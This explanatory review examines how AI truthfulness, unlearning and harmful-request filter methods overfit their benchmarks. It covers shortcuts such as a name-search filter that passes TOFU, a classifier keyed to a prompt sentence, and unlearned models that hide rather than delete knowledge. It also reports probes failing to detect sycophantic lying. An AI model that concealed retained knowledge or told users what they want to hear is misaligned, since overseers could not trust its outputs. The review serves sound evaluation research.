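Li and colleagues used the questions to find directions, to choose settings and to test the result. They chose the number of heads and the strength using 81 questions, half for fitting and half for validation. For most other results, they used two-fold cross-validation:

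1. Divide the 817 questions into two halves.
2. Train the probes on four-fifths of the first half, and use the remaining fifth to rank the heads.
3. Calculate the truthful directions from the whole first half.
4. Score the modified model on the second half.
5. Swap the halves, repeat, and combine the two sets of answers.

Every question is therefore scored with directions found on other questions. If the directions had only captured particular answers, the gain would have disappeared on the half of the questions not used to find them. The 81 questions used to choose settings reappear in the test, but they are only a tenth of it, and choosing two settings this way could hardly add 30 points.

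Cross-validation protects much less against quirks of the whole dataset, because both halves share them. The same three people wrote all the questions, mostly about misconceptions, and considered GPT-3's weaknesses when deciding which to write or keep. About a quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A method that only made the model more inclined to deny things could therefore improve its score on both halves.

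In one baseline, Li and colleagues put TruthfulQA questions and correct answers into LLaMA-7B's prompt. This raised its score from 30.5% to 49.5%, more than their intervention achieved from a similar share of the questions. The examples would seldom have contained answers to the other questions, so much of this rise probably came from showing the model what kind of answer scores well.

The automatic judge was also trained on answers to these 817 questions, so its ratings could reflect their quirks. Li and colleagues checked it by rating answers themselves without knowing which came from the modified model. The judge slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness, but they saw no sign that it favoured their method.

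### Answer-choice shortcuts

*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy on the multiple-choice version with the question hidden. This estimate came from a hand analysis of 256 questions, on which random guessing would get about 22%. One rule eliminates any option that implies another. For example, a question about the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" offers both "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana" as its meaning. These are equivalent and only one option can be correct, so both must be wrong. Another rule picks the option least like the rest. A working program that used a language model to apply the rules reached 66.6%.

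These rules work only when a model sees all the answer options together. The tests of inference-time intervention calculated the probability of each answer separately, so the rules cannot explain its multiple-choice results. They matter more for later evaluations that show a model all the options at once.

TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false answer. They found that models performed very similarly on both versions, which suggests that most had not been using the shortcuts.

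In the repaired version, an answer's style still helps predict whether it is true. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, described each answer by six surface features, such as its length, the number of negations and the amount of hedging. A simple classifier using only these features told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the negation count, its accuracy fell to 62.5%.

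This result also shows the limits of cross-validation. Namjoo and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation and kept both answers to a question in the same fold, yet their classifier passed without any information about whether an answer was true. A probe trained on the same kind of data could rely partly on the same cues, and its score on held-out questions would not show this.

Namjoo and colleagues caution that a negative answer is often the natural response to a misconception, so the negations are not just a drafting error. They removed the pairs that most reinforced the pattern, leaving 476 of 790. On the remaining pairs, the six features do barely better than chance. They also cite a language model trained on the answers alone that reached 83% on the repaired version, but such a model can use world knowledge as well as style.

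### DoLa and the rankings on TruthfulQA

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method that needs no labelled answers. A language model normally chooses its next word using the probabilities from its final layer, but researchers can also calculate next-word probabilities from earlier layers. In one example, about the capital of Washington State, the wrong answer, Seattle, has about the same probability at every layer, while the right answer, Olympia, becomes more probable in the later ones. DoLa finds the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the final layer's and favours words that gained probability between the two. It considers only words at least a tenth as probable as the final layer's top choice.

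DoLa raised the combined truthfulness and informativeness score by 12 to 17 points on four sizes of LLaMA. Its developers had little opportunity to overfit because they used two-fold validation on the multiple-choice questions to pick one of just two to four groups of layers in each model. The gains on StrategyQA, a test of multi-step reasoning, were 1 to 4 points.

Chuang and colleagues compared DoLa with inference-time intervention on LLaMA-7B. The intervention scored higher on written answers, 43.5% to 40.8%, but DoLa scored higher on MC1, 32.2% to 25.9%. The intervention's figures match those in Li and colleagues' paper, where the unmodified model scored 30.5% on written answers. Chuang and colleagues measured 26.9% for the same model. DoLa therefore gained 13.9 points over the baseline in its paper, and the intervention gained 13.0 over the baseline in its own. The ranking on written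 answers depends on whether scores or gains are compared, and the difference in gains is too small to decide between the methods.

Other groups extended the intervention. *Truth Forest* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used several probes at right angles to one another instead of a single direction. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used probes to monitor the answer as the model writes it. When the probes indicate that an answer is going wrong, the method goes back ten tokens (words or parts of words) and rewrites from there with a push proportional to the size of the problem.

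Cheng and colleagues compared their method with several others on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a conversational model. On TruthfulQA's written answers, the unmodified model scored 66.5%, the original intervention 76.1% and their main version 80.6%. Contrastive activation addition, a rival method that adds the average difference between paired good and bad examples, scored 60.0%. On six other tests, all multiple-choice and covering subjects such as common sense and sentiment, this rival averaged 66.8% and the original intervention 65.8%. The original intervention thus led the rival by 16 points on TruthfulQA but trailed it by one point on the other tests, although the change from written answers to multiple choice may account for some of this.

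### Transfer to other questions

Li and colleagues applied the directions and settings from TruthfulQA, unchanged, to three other tests. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which uses real Google searches, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects.

These gains are not directly comparable with the 33-point gain, which comes from written answers by a different model. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, the intervention raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy by only 0.2 to 3.1 points, depending on the set-up. In the same multiple-choice format, the gain was no smaller on the other tests. It is unknown whether the much larger gains in written answers would also transfer.

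Cheng and colleagues repeated the transfer test with LLaMA2-7B-Chat and their own method, again using directions from TruthfulQA. The table gives gains in MC2.

| Method | TruthfulQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 15.5 | 9.7 | 6.3 |
| Lead of the newer method | 9.4 | 2.8 | 1.1 |

Both methods still helped on the new questions, and the newer one still did better, but its lead shrank by about 70% on one test and almost 90% on the other. The tests differ in difficulty, so these percentages are rough, but the older method's gain changed little. This is the expected pattern if part of the newer method's advantage is specific to TruthfulQA.

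The transfer tests also have a weakness, because machine-written false answers can differ from true ones in style. Natural Questions and TriviaQA come with only correct answers, so Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write the false ones, and Cheng and colleagues followed their format. Namjoo and colleagues found an extreme difference in length in HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting made-up answers, where the false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3.

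Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, found much worse transfer when they used probes to detect false text. Two kinds of probe trained on TruthfulQA were 82.3% and 77.1% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA data, but averaged 54.4% and 50.7% on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the model whether an answer was correct gave 63% accuracy on both TruthfulQA and the other datasets.

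More varied training data helped a lot. Probes trained on 41 datasets reached about 70% on the same eight held-out datasets. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The problem was therefore that TruthfulQA is too narrow, and more questions of the same kind would probably not have solved it.

The two sets of findings are compatible. The eight datasets included news summaries and story endings, which resemble TruthfulQA less than trivia questions do. Detecting falsehoods is also a different task from steering a model. A detector needs a cut-off between true and false, and one that suits one dataset may be wrong for another even if the direction is still useful. Liu and colleagues did not test whether their directions could change what a model writes.

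In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) examined which kinds of truth share a direction. They trained probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. But the probes failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. They also failed when the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement went against what the user expected.

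Ying and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random true example above a random false one. It needs no cut-off, and 0.5 means guessing. The probes scored about 0.55 on both kinds of lying. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, so a general direction exists, but training on one kind of truth didn't find it.

However, general directions were worse for steering. Ying and colleagues steered a small Llama model along different directions and tested it on 1,024 factual questions. Most domain-specific directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers, while the general direction slightly reduced it. Steering mostly changed the model's confidence without reversing its answers. A method fitted to common misconceptions may therefore improve factual answers without making a model less likely to tell users what they want to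 hear.

### Sun's controlled comparison

In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) tested 15 methods on newer models already trained to follow instructions. The study covers five models and three benchmarks, though not every combination, and most of the evidence comes from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Without any of these methods, that model gave answers that a larger Llama model judged both truthful and informative on 61.1% of the 817 questions.

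Sun used six controls, each to check for a different way a gain can be misleading. The table shows their results for TRACE-LD, a small trained add-on (an adapter) that adjusts the model's word probabilities.

| Control | What it guards against | Result for the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Train on HaluEval, with no TruthfulQA questions | Gains from having seen the test | −2.0 points, against +7.5 for an earlier version trained on about 27% of the test questions |
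| Have three different models judge the same answers | Gains that depend on one judge | −2.0, −1.5 and −2.3 points |
| Compare with simple changes to how randomly the model picks words | Crediting a method with what a free setting can do | +1.0 on 100 questions, against +2.0 for each of two simple changes |
| Check answer length and refusals | Gains from a change in style | +0.5 on 200 questions, but −2.7 on the 185 where the unmodified model had not answered "I have no comment" |
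| Calculate confidence intervals by resampling questions | Mistaking noise for improvement | −4.9 to +1.1 around the −2.0 estimate |
| Repeat the evaluation | Relying on one lucky run | The same judge, run again on the same answers, moved the result from −2.0 to +1.0 |

Sun reports two experiments that give conflicting evidence about leakage. In the first, the fall from +7.5 to −2.0 looks like clear leakage. The 27% of questions seen in training could account for the whole gain if the adapter gained about 28 points on them, which is possible because the unmodified model fails on almost 40%. In the second, an adapter with the same 27% overlap lost 1.5 points and one trained without overlap gained 1.5, so seeing test questions appears to have made the score slightly worse.

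The two results need not conflict, because Sun describes the second experiment, which varied the amount of overlap, as a "logits-only" study, separate from the tests of the full adapter. (Logits are the raw scores behind a model's word probabilities.) The fall from +7.5 to −2.0 cannot be attributed to overlap alone, because those two runs also differed in their training examples and in how the model generated its answers. Sun warns that neither comparison isolates memorisation in the full adapter. That would require training the same adapter with and without the overlapping questions, keeping everything else fixed, and scoring the overlapping questions separately.

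The adapter trained on HaluEval also lost 5.8 points on HaluEval itself. Its poor result on TruthfulQA is therefore weak evidence that a real improvement failed to transfer, since the adapter did not improve even on its own source. The length difference that Namjoo and colleagues found in HaluEval may partly explain the loss, because an adapter trained on those answers could learn about length instead of truth.

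Sun also found no gain from DoLa or inference-time intervention. The best of seven DoLa settings scored 1 point below the unmodified model on 200 questions, and the best of four intervention strengths scored 2 points below it on 100. Samples this small could miss a gain of a few points, but the results make gains as large as the original ones unlikely in this set-up.

Sun's results don't show that the original gains were false. Sun wrote new versions of both methods because the official DoLa code doesn't support Llama-3. Sun used intervention strengths from 0.5 to 5, while Li and colleagues used 15 to 20. If the units are the same, Sun tested a much weaker intervention. Sun also used different models and judges, and does not dispute the gains on older models.

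Instruction training alone can't explain the difference, since Cheng and colleagues found that the intervention added 9.6 points on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, which also had such training. Their results for a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, are closer to Sun's, with the intervention adding only about 1 point on MC1. Ying and colleagues' work suggests one reason directions might not carry over between models. When a base model was trained into a chat model, sycophantic lying moved further from the other kinds of falsehood in the model's internal activity.

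The most helpful methods in Sun's study were prompts that made the model reason or revise. Asking it to reason step by step added 12.0 points on 200 TruthfulQA questions and 5.6 points on 500 TriviaQA questions. A version that also told the model to act as a fact-checker and consider common beliefs added 19.1 points on all 817 TruthfulQA questions. Sun kept this result out of the main comparison because the prompt describes what TruthfulQA tests. Such a description can fit a prompt to the benchmark even if the prompt contains none of the benchmark's questions.

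Asking the model to criticise and rewrite its answers added 3.1 points across all 817 questions (confidence interval 0.5 to 5.6). When Sun had other models judge the same answers, there was a gain of 2.7 points under a Qwen model but a loss of 3.9 under OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The disagreement came mostly from the 408 rewrites that were longer than the original answers, which gained 7.1 points under the original judge and lost 7.4 under Astra. The 382 shorter rewrites showed no clear difference under any judge.

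The rewrites had an advantage unrelated to self-criticism, because Sun's program allowed 256 tokens for a rewrite but only 128 for a first answer. Of the 817 first answers, 595 stopped mid-sentence. Without human ratings, no one can tell which judge was right about the longer rewrites. Sun could not recover the step-by-step answers, so one judge's scores are still the only evidence for the 12-point gain on TruthfulQA.

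## Unlearning methods tuned to TOFU and WMDP

Unlearning methods, which are meant to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model, can exploit the form of their benchmarks' questions, much as methods tuned to TruthfulQA can exploit the style of its answers. A company may want its model to forget a private person's details, a copyrighted book or information that could help someone cause mass harm. Retraining a large model from scratch for each request would be too expensive, so most unlearning methods adjust the finished model. Researchers judge these methods mainly on a few public benchmarks.

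### The ideal comparison and its substitutes

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines ideal unlearning of a subset F of a training dataset D as producing a model indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on D without F. In practice, some stated measure of the distance between the two models must stay below a limit. A model that meets this standard need not refuse questions about F. A model that has never read about a person may guess when asked about them, and it will sometimes be partly right.

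Researchers can rarely compare a large unlearned model with one retrained without the data to be forgotten, because retraining costs too much and they often lack the training data. Most benchmarks therefore test whether the model fails one set of questions (the forget set) and still answers another (the retain set).

The ideal test of unlearning compares the resulting model with one that never saw the removed material. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) made this practical by using invented knowledge. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, and the researchers trained existing language models on all 4,000 pairs. An unlearning method has to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors (1%, 5% or 10%) while preserving what it knows about the other invented authors, real authors and the world. Because the invented authors appear nowhere else, a model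 trained only on the retained ones has never seen the material to be forgotten and is a true reference.

TOFU's main forgetting score is based on a truth ratio for each forget question, which is the average probability of five wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded right answer, with each probability adjusted for length. A model that remembers the author has a low ratio. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of the never-trained model. Maini and colleagues call the test's p-value "forget quality", and a value near 1 means the two sets of ratios are almost the same.

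Lower values are harder to interpret because they depend on the number of questions. The 1% task has only 40 forget questions, so the two distributions must differ by about 30 percentage points somewhere before the p-value falls below 0.05. On the 10% task, with 400 questions, a difference of about 10 points is enough. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried in January 2024 unlearned effectively. By June, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1% task.

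WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has no comparison model that was never trained on the material to be unlearned. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, although *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for comparing unlearning methods, lists 3,668. The questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but not dangerous to publish. A method does well if it lowers a model's accuracy on them towards the 25% expected from guessing without changing its accuracy on MMLU, a 57-subject exam.

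*MUSE* (2024), the third widely used benchmark, uses news articles and books. It tests whether a model still recites the text, answers questions about it, or shows signs of having trained on it. It also tests whether the model remains useful and whether the unlearning method still works when removals are larger or repeated. GPT-4 generated the questions, each with a short answer copied word for word from the text.

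### A name search and an added phrase

*Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, first posted October 2024, revised 2025) surveyed the 72 papers from 2024 in a public list of unlearning research. Of these, 82% used separate forget and retain questions, almost half used one of just five benchmarks, and 31% used TOFU or WMDP. The list may reflect its curator's interests, but in December 2025 *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* still called TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning language models.

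Thaker and colleagues then showed that a simple filter could pass TOFU without any unlearning. The filter searches each question and the model's answer for the full name of an author on the forget list, and if it finds one, it replaces the answer with a refusal. It refused every forget question on the 1% and 5% tasks and 99.7% on the 10% task, where one question-answer pair gave only a surname. It did not change the answer to any retain question. The search works because Maini and colleagues told GPT-4 to put the author's full name in each question, and almost every pair has it in the question or the answer.

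The filter would not score well on forget quality, since a fixed refusal does not resemble a never-trained model's guess. Thaker and colleagues note that the filter leaves the truth ratio undefined. It does succeed on the simpler measure of whether the model still gives the right answer, which matters because Yoon and colleagues report that several later papers use TOFU's questions but drop the comparison with a never-trained model.

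ECO, a method published in 2024, unintentionally has the same weakness as the name search, which nobody proposed as a serious method. ECO uses a classifier to decide whether a question concerns forgotten material and, if so, corrupts the numbers that represent the question inside the model. Its developers reported the best results to date on both TOFU and WMDP, but they trained the classifier for WMDP on the test questions instead of the texts WMDP provides for unlearning.

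The standard test software starts every question with a sentence saying that multiple-choice questions on a named topic follow. For the retain questions, the topic was generally a "college" subject, such as college biology, but the word "college" did not appear for the WMDP questions. According to Thaker and colleagues, ECO's classifier had learned to rely on this difference and separated the two sets perfectly. When they removed the added sentence, its accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing. The result applies to the first version of the ECO paper.

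### Joined questions and a changed answer choice

Both shortcuts work only if each question is clearly about either forgotten or retained material. Real users don't keep the two apart, so Thaker and colleagues made small changes to the benchmark questions that mixed them. They avoided jailbreaks and other hostile prompts, reasoning that a method should at least handle ordinary questions on the benchmark's subject.

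One test on TOFU joined a question about a forgotten author to one about a retained author. In one example, a model never trained on the forgotten author invented an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly. A model trained to prefer refusals answered neither, while ECO answered both correctly, revealing that it still had information about the forgotten author. Across the full task of forgetting 10% of the authors, both methods did much worse on questions about retained authors when these were paired with questions about forgotten ones, usually because they refused the pair.

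A third method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make the forgotten answers less likely. It scored lower than the other two on single retain questions, but joining the questions barely changed its score. A ranking based on single questions would therefore undervalue gradient ascent for users who ask about several people at once.

On WMDP, Thaker and colleagues tested RMU, the main baseline from the original WMDP paper. RMU retrains a model so that its internal activity is scrambled on dangerous text and normal on harmless text. It works fairly well by the benchmark's own measures. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, while average MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But that small average drop obscures a large one in a subject closely related to the target, as accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%.

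They then replaced one wrong option in each of the MMLU questions with the name of a well-known virus that appears often in the unlearning texts, leaving out questions where the virus might have been a correct answer. The original model generally did slightly better with the new option, presumably because it was easy to rule out. RMU's accuracy fell by 28%, to near chance. A version of RMU with extra training against attacks did worse than chance in every category.

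Thaker and colleagues tested three methods on the joined questions and two on the changed options, which is too few to show how common such failures are. But the drops for the methods that failed are far too large to be noise.

### Why more questions of the same kind would not help

Fresh questions expose overfitting to particular questions but not to a test's format, because questions produced the same way contain the same shortcut. If Maini and colleagues generated another thousand authors with the same prompt, almost every question-answer pair would again contain a full name, and the filter would need only a longer list. A million new MMLU questions run through the same software would include the same added sentence.

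Thaker and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise dangerous questions, using the texts supplied with WMDP, but it did no better than chance on the test questions. They attributed this to the difference between articles and multiple-choice questions. They then trained it on half of the test questions and used it to block questions from the other half. The language model's accuracy on the held-out biology questions fell to 31.7%, about as low as with RMU, and was nearly the same when they included the training questions. By the usual standard, this second classifier had not overfitted, but the failure of the first suggests that recognising dangerous material in one format may not carry over to another.

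Holding out some questions still protects against other faults. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) kept 400 of TOFU's retain questions out of unlearning and used them for evaluation. This shows whether a method preserves only the answers to questions used during unlearning, but the 400 questions have the same format as the rest, much as both halves of TruthfulQA shared its negation patterns.

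Thaker and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include several question formats and keep some of them hidden from developers. They also ask developers to state which kinds of questioner a method should withstand. Otherwise, nobody can say whether joined questions are a fair test.

### Testing the metrics on models with known contents

A low score can mean either that a model has lost some knowledge or that it still has the knowledge but does not output it, so researchers need to know which scores to trust. Dorna and colleagues built models knowing what information each contained, then tested the metrics on them. Three of TOFU's five creators also worked on this project.

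They used Llama-3.2 1B, a small model, and the 20 authors from TOFU's 10% task. They built 60 models as follows:

1. Train 30 models that have the knowledge. Some learn it from the original questions and answers, some from reworded answers and some from biographies.
2. Train 30 models that lack it. Some learn only the retained authors, some also learn wrong answers about the 20 authors, and some learn biographies of real celebrities instead.
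3. Within each group, vary the learning rate and the length of training so that the models differ in other ways too.
4. Apply each metric to all 60 models and measure how well it separates the two groups.

The faithfulness score is the AUROC for telling the two groups apart. The variety matters because a metric that responded only to TOFU's original wording would miss models that learned the same facts from a biography.

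Dorna and colleagues also measured robustness on about 400 models produced by real unlearning methods. They kept only those that remained useful and appeared to have forgotten the authors. In one test, they briefly retrained each model on the forgotten material. If unlearning only hid the knowledge, the model should recover it faster than a model never trained on that material can learn it, so a metric scores lower if its readings return unusually fast. In the other test, they stored each model's weights at lower precision. This adds no information, so a metric scores lower if the knowledge seems to return. The final score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, an average that stays low if either part is low.

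| Metric | What it measures | Faithfulness | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | How little of the answer the model needs before it can complete the rest | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | Share of the answer's tokens predicted correctly | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio (modified) | Probability of a right answer relative to a wrong one | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
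| Paraphrased probability | Probability of a reworded right answer | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | Word overlap, tested with paraphrases | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Probability | Probability of the original answer | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | Word overlap with the original answer | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | Word overlap after a prompt that starts the answer | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
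| Four membership tests | Signs that the model has seen the text before | 0.81–0.93 | 0.48–0.57 | 0.61–0.71 |

In about a fifth of comparisons, simple word overlap ranks a model that has the knowledge below one that doesn't. One reason is that TOFU's answers are long, so a model can match much of the wording without knowing the fact. The truth ratio is best at separating models that have the knowledge from those that don't, but its values often jump back after brief retraining.

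This is a better check than comparing a metric with other metrics, because the right answer is known, but it covers only one small model and one benchmark. Each of the 60 models either learned the facts or never saw them, and none learned to conceal facts it knew. The faithfulness scores therefore provide little evidence about concealment, which only the robustness tests address.

### One set of models, two rankings

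Dorna and colleagues next compared eight unlearning methods on the same task, using reworded questions to make overfitting to TOFU's wording less likely. They allotted each method 27 tuning trials, although the settings they list come to 20 for two methods and 24 for another. For each method, they picked the variant with the highest harmonic mean of a forgetting score, based on the four best metrics in the table above, and a usefulness score.

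They left privacy out of this choice because the privacy score measures how closely the unlearned model matches one never trained on the data to be forgotten, using the four membership tests, and a developer in a real case would have no such model. They included privacy in the final ranking, and an appendix ranks the same models without it.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Rank with privacy (score) | Rank without privacy (score) |
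|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1 (0.53) | 6 (0.49) |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 2 (0.52) | 5 (0.53) |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 3 (0.42) | 7 (0.40) |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 4= (0.15) | 2 (0.76) |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 4= (0.15) | 4 (0.69) |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 4= (0.15) | 8 (0.14) |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 7 (0.14) | 3 (0.71) |
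| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 8 (0.009) | 1 (0.87) |

GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forgotten material with normal training on the rest, moves from last place to first. SimNPO, a gentler method that also lowers the probability of the forgotten answers, moves from first to sixth. Both rankings use the same models and scores and differ only in the rule for combining the scores.

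The scores of the never-trained model suggest that the ranking with privacy suits deletion better. Its forgetting score is only 0.31, because even a model that never saw these authors gives some probability to the right answers and gets some of the words right. Its usefulness score is 0.99. Without privacy, these two scores combine to about 0.47, although the appendix table repeats the 0.58 from the ranking with privacy. Six of the eight methods therefore outscore the model they should imitate. GradDiff comes first by suppressing the forgotten answers far below the level of a model that never learned them, which the membership tests detect.

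Dorna and colleagues warn that the choice of variant can also change rankings significantly. Their selection rule rewards as much forgetting as possible, so it favours variants that forget too much, and the final ranking then penalises those variants for poor privacy. This may partly explain GradDiff's last place, since a milder variant might have come closer to the never-trained model but would not have been selected. The two-part ranking has the opposite bias, because it scores methods on the same quantity used to pick their variants.

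Dorna and colleagues defend tuning on the forget set itself on the grounds that it is exactly what the developer has to remove, whereas a test set in ordinary machine learning stands in for future cases. This is a fair argument for TOFU's facts but not for the wording of its questions, since users can ask about those facts in any form. The argument is weaker still for WMDP, whose questions only stand in for the knowledge that developers want to remove.

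### Repeated tuning in 2026

Developers of unlearning methods have a particular reason to keep checking the benchmark. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training loss, the quantity a method minimises, changes steadily during unlearning, while benchmark performance first improves and then gets worse. Developers therefore can't tell from the loss when to stop. Settings that work for one model or dataset also often fail on another, so developers must search again for each new case.

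Yang and colleagues propose a way to tune unlearning methods with about 70% less computing time. They run a method twice, blend the weights (the internal numbers) of the original model and the two resulting models in different proportions, and score each blend on TOFU. Six to eight blends replace most of the training runs. The blends also beat conventional tuning on the main statistical score in all 42 pairings of method and model.

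This saves computing time but doesn't reduce reuse of the test. The search picks the blend with the best extraction strength on the forget and retain questions, and extraction strength is also part of the main score, so the overlap could inflate the improvement. A second score, from a language model that judged fluency, relevance and correctness, rose in 41 of the 42 pairings, which suggests that much of the gain is real, at least on TOFU's questions. Like the ranking without privacy, the selection rule also treats complete failure on the forget questions as ideal.

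The two scores rank the methods differently. Among seven conventionally tuned methods on Llama-3.2-3B, WGA came second on the statistical score with 8.2 but second to last on the judge's score with 0.4, compared with 6.3 for the original model. LUNAR, which steers the model towards saying it can't answer, came fourth on the statistical score and second on the judge's. A developer who tuned WGA on the statistical score alone could end up with a model whose replies to the forget questions are close to useless.

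### Unlearning in agents

*K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests unlearning in agents, systems in which a model reasons in steps and uses tools such as a search engine or database. The benchmark contains 5,000 fictitious people with four private facts each, and methods must remove 1,000 of them. TOFU and MUSE check only the final answer, while K-Bench also checks the agent's reasoning, tool requests, tool results, retrieved documents and a summary the agent writes afterwards. A fact that should have been removed counts as a leak if it appears in any of these.

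When the facts were in the agent's prompt or its searchable records, tests in the style of TOFU and MUSE found no leak, but agents built on Llama-3.1-8B revealed the facts in 22% to 86% of queries. The design made this gap almost inevitable, because those tests examine what a model has learned and the model had never learned these facts. A TOFU score is therefore not enough to certify a whole product, but the result does not count against methods that change only the model.

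K-Bench's results for facts stored in the model itself are more relevant to comparing rival methods. Yu and colleagues tested 20 published methods on these facts, and none demonstrably removed them. The best-ranked method differed between base models, so a ranking on one may not hold on another. Yu and colleagues had to adapt the methods to the new setting, and they say their results neither confirm nor refute the claims made on the original benchmarks.

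Some low leak rates came from agents that no longer worked. In one control, Yu and colleagues added extra training unrelated to the people to be forgotten. The agent then broke down on 93% of queries and leaked nothing. K-Bench therefore lowers a method's score if the agent stops working or loses facts it should keep.

Only input corruption, the approach behind ECO, hid the chosen facts while preserving the rest. It scored 0.91 and 0.92 out of 1 on two of the three base models, so the flaw in ECO's first WMDP classifier didn't rule out the general approach. But K-Bench's version replaces names with noise, and the benchmark's sample questions name the person. The facts also remain in the model. A fair test would include questions that identify people without naming them.

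### Deletion and non-disclosure

Many of these disagreements arise because researchers use "unlearning" for different goals. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word for deletion, judged by comparison with a model that was never trained on the data. On that view, TOFU's forget quality measures unlearning, while WMDP measures how far a method suppresses an ability. *MUSE* mixes the two, since it compares privacy with that of a retrained model but scores less recitation as better, even below the retrained model's level.

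To show why the difference matters, they describe a developer who trains a model on mathematical reasoning that the developer had no right to use, and then has to make the model unlearn it. A model that refuses the original problems would pass a test made of those problems. But if the training had also made the model better at mathematics in general, it would keep that improvement, which could be detected only by testing it on new problems and comparing it with a model never trained on that reasoning.

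The opposing view is that not answering is often enough, and Yoon and colleagues consider it reasonable. Someone worried about dangerous knowledge cares whether users can get it out of the model, and may prefer a refusal to a confident guess from a model never trained on that knowledge. Retraining a frontier model for comparison is also rarely practical. They reply that developers can pursue this goal under another name, such as suppression, and should evaluate it on its own terms. They add that a model that refuses a fixed set of prompts may still reveal the knowledge when the prompts change or someone attacks the model.

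How to read the two rankings in *OpenUnlearning* depends on the goal. For deletion, the relevant ranking is the one that includes privacy, which favours SimNPO. For non-disclosure, GradDiff's extreme forgetting is not a fault in itself, but it ranked first in a test that used ordinary questions and did not alter the model after unlearning. Before relying on that result, a developer would need to compare GradDiff with its rivals after brief retraining and on question formats not used in tuning.

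## Harmful-request filters scored on public prompt collections

The name search that passed TOFU was a crude filter, a program that checks requests or answers without changing the model. Developers build far more capable filters, also called guard models, to block many kinds of harmful requests, and often train and test them on public collections of prompts. In a 2025 comparison, the filter that did best on public prompts got only a third of newly written ones right. Severe overfitting may explain the drop, but the new prompts also differed from the old ones in other ways.

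### Misses and false alarms

A guard model is usually a language model trained to classify text. It reads a user's request or another model's answer, often with a list of forbidden subjects, and outputs a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". Its errors are either misses, which let harmful requests through, or false alarms, which block harmless ones.

Filters that miss fewer attacks usually raise more false alarms. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used the same language model as a filter under four different instructions. It caught 11% of one class of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1.4% under one instruction, and 93% with a false-alarm rate of 18.9% under another. Catch rates are therefore comparable only at similar false-alarm rates.

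Many papers combine the two errors in an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of harmful prompts caught and the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. The score depends heavily on the mix of prompts. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) describes a Polish test in which 97% of the prompts involve crime. A filter that labelled every prompt as crime and did nothing else would get a pooled F1 of 0.910 out of 1.

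Filters also differ in what they classify as harmful. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes an Alibaba filter with a third label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. On seven English benchmarks, the largest version averages 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode, while a rival, PolyGuard, averages 87.0. But the published average for Qwen3Guard is 90.0, because it uses the better mode's score on each benchmark. The report discloses this, and a user with a clear policy could reasonably choose a mode in advance. Choosing it from the test scores, however, creates a selection effect that here moves Qwen3Guard ahead of PolyGuard.

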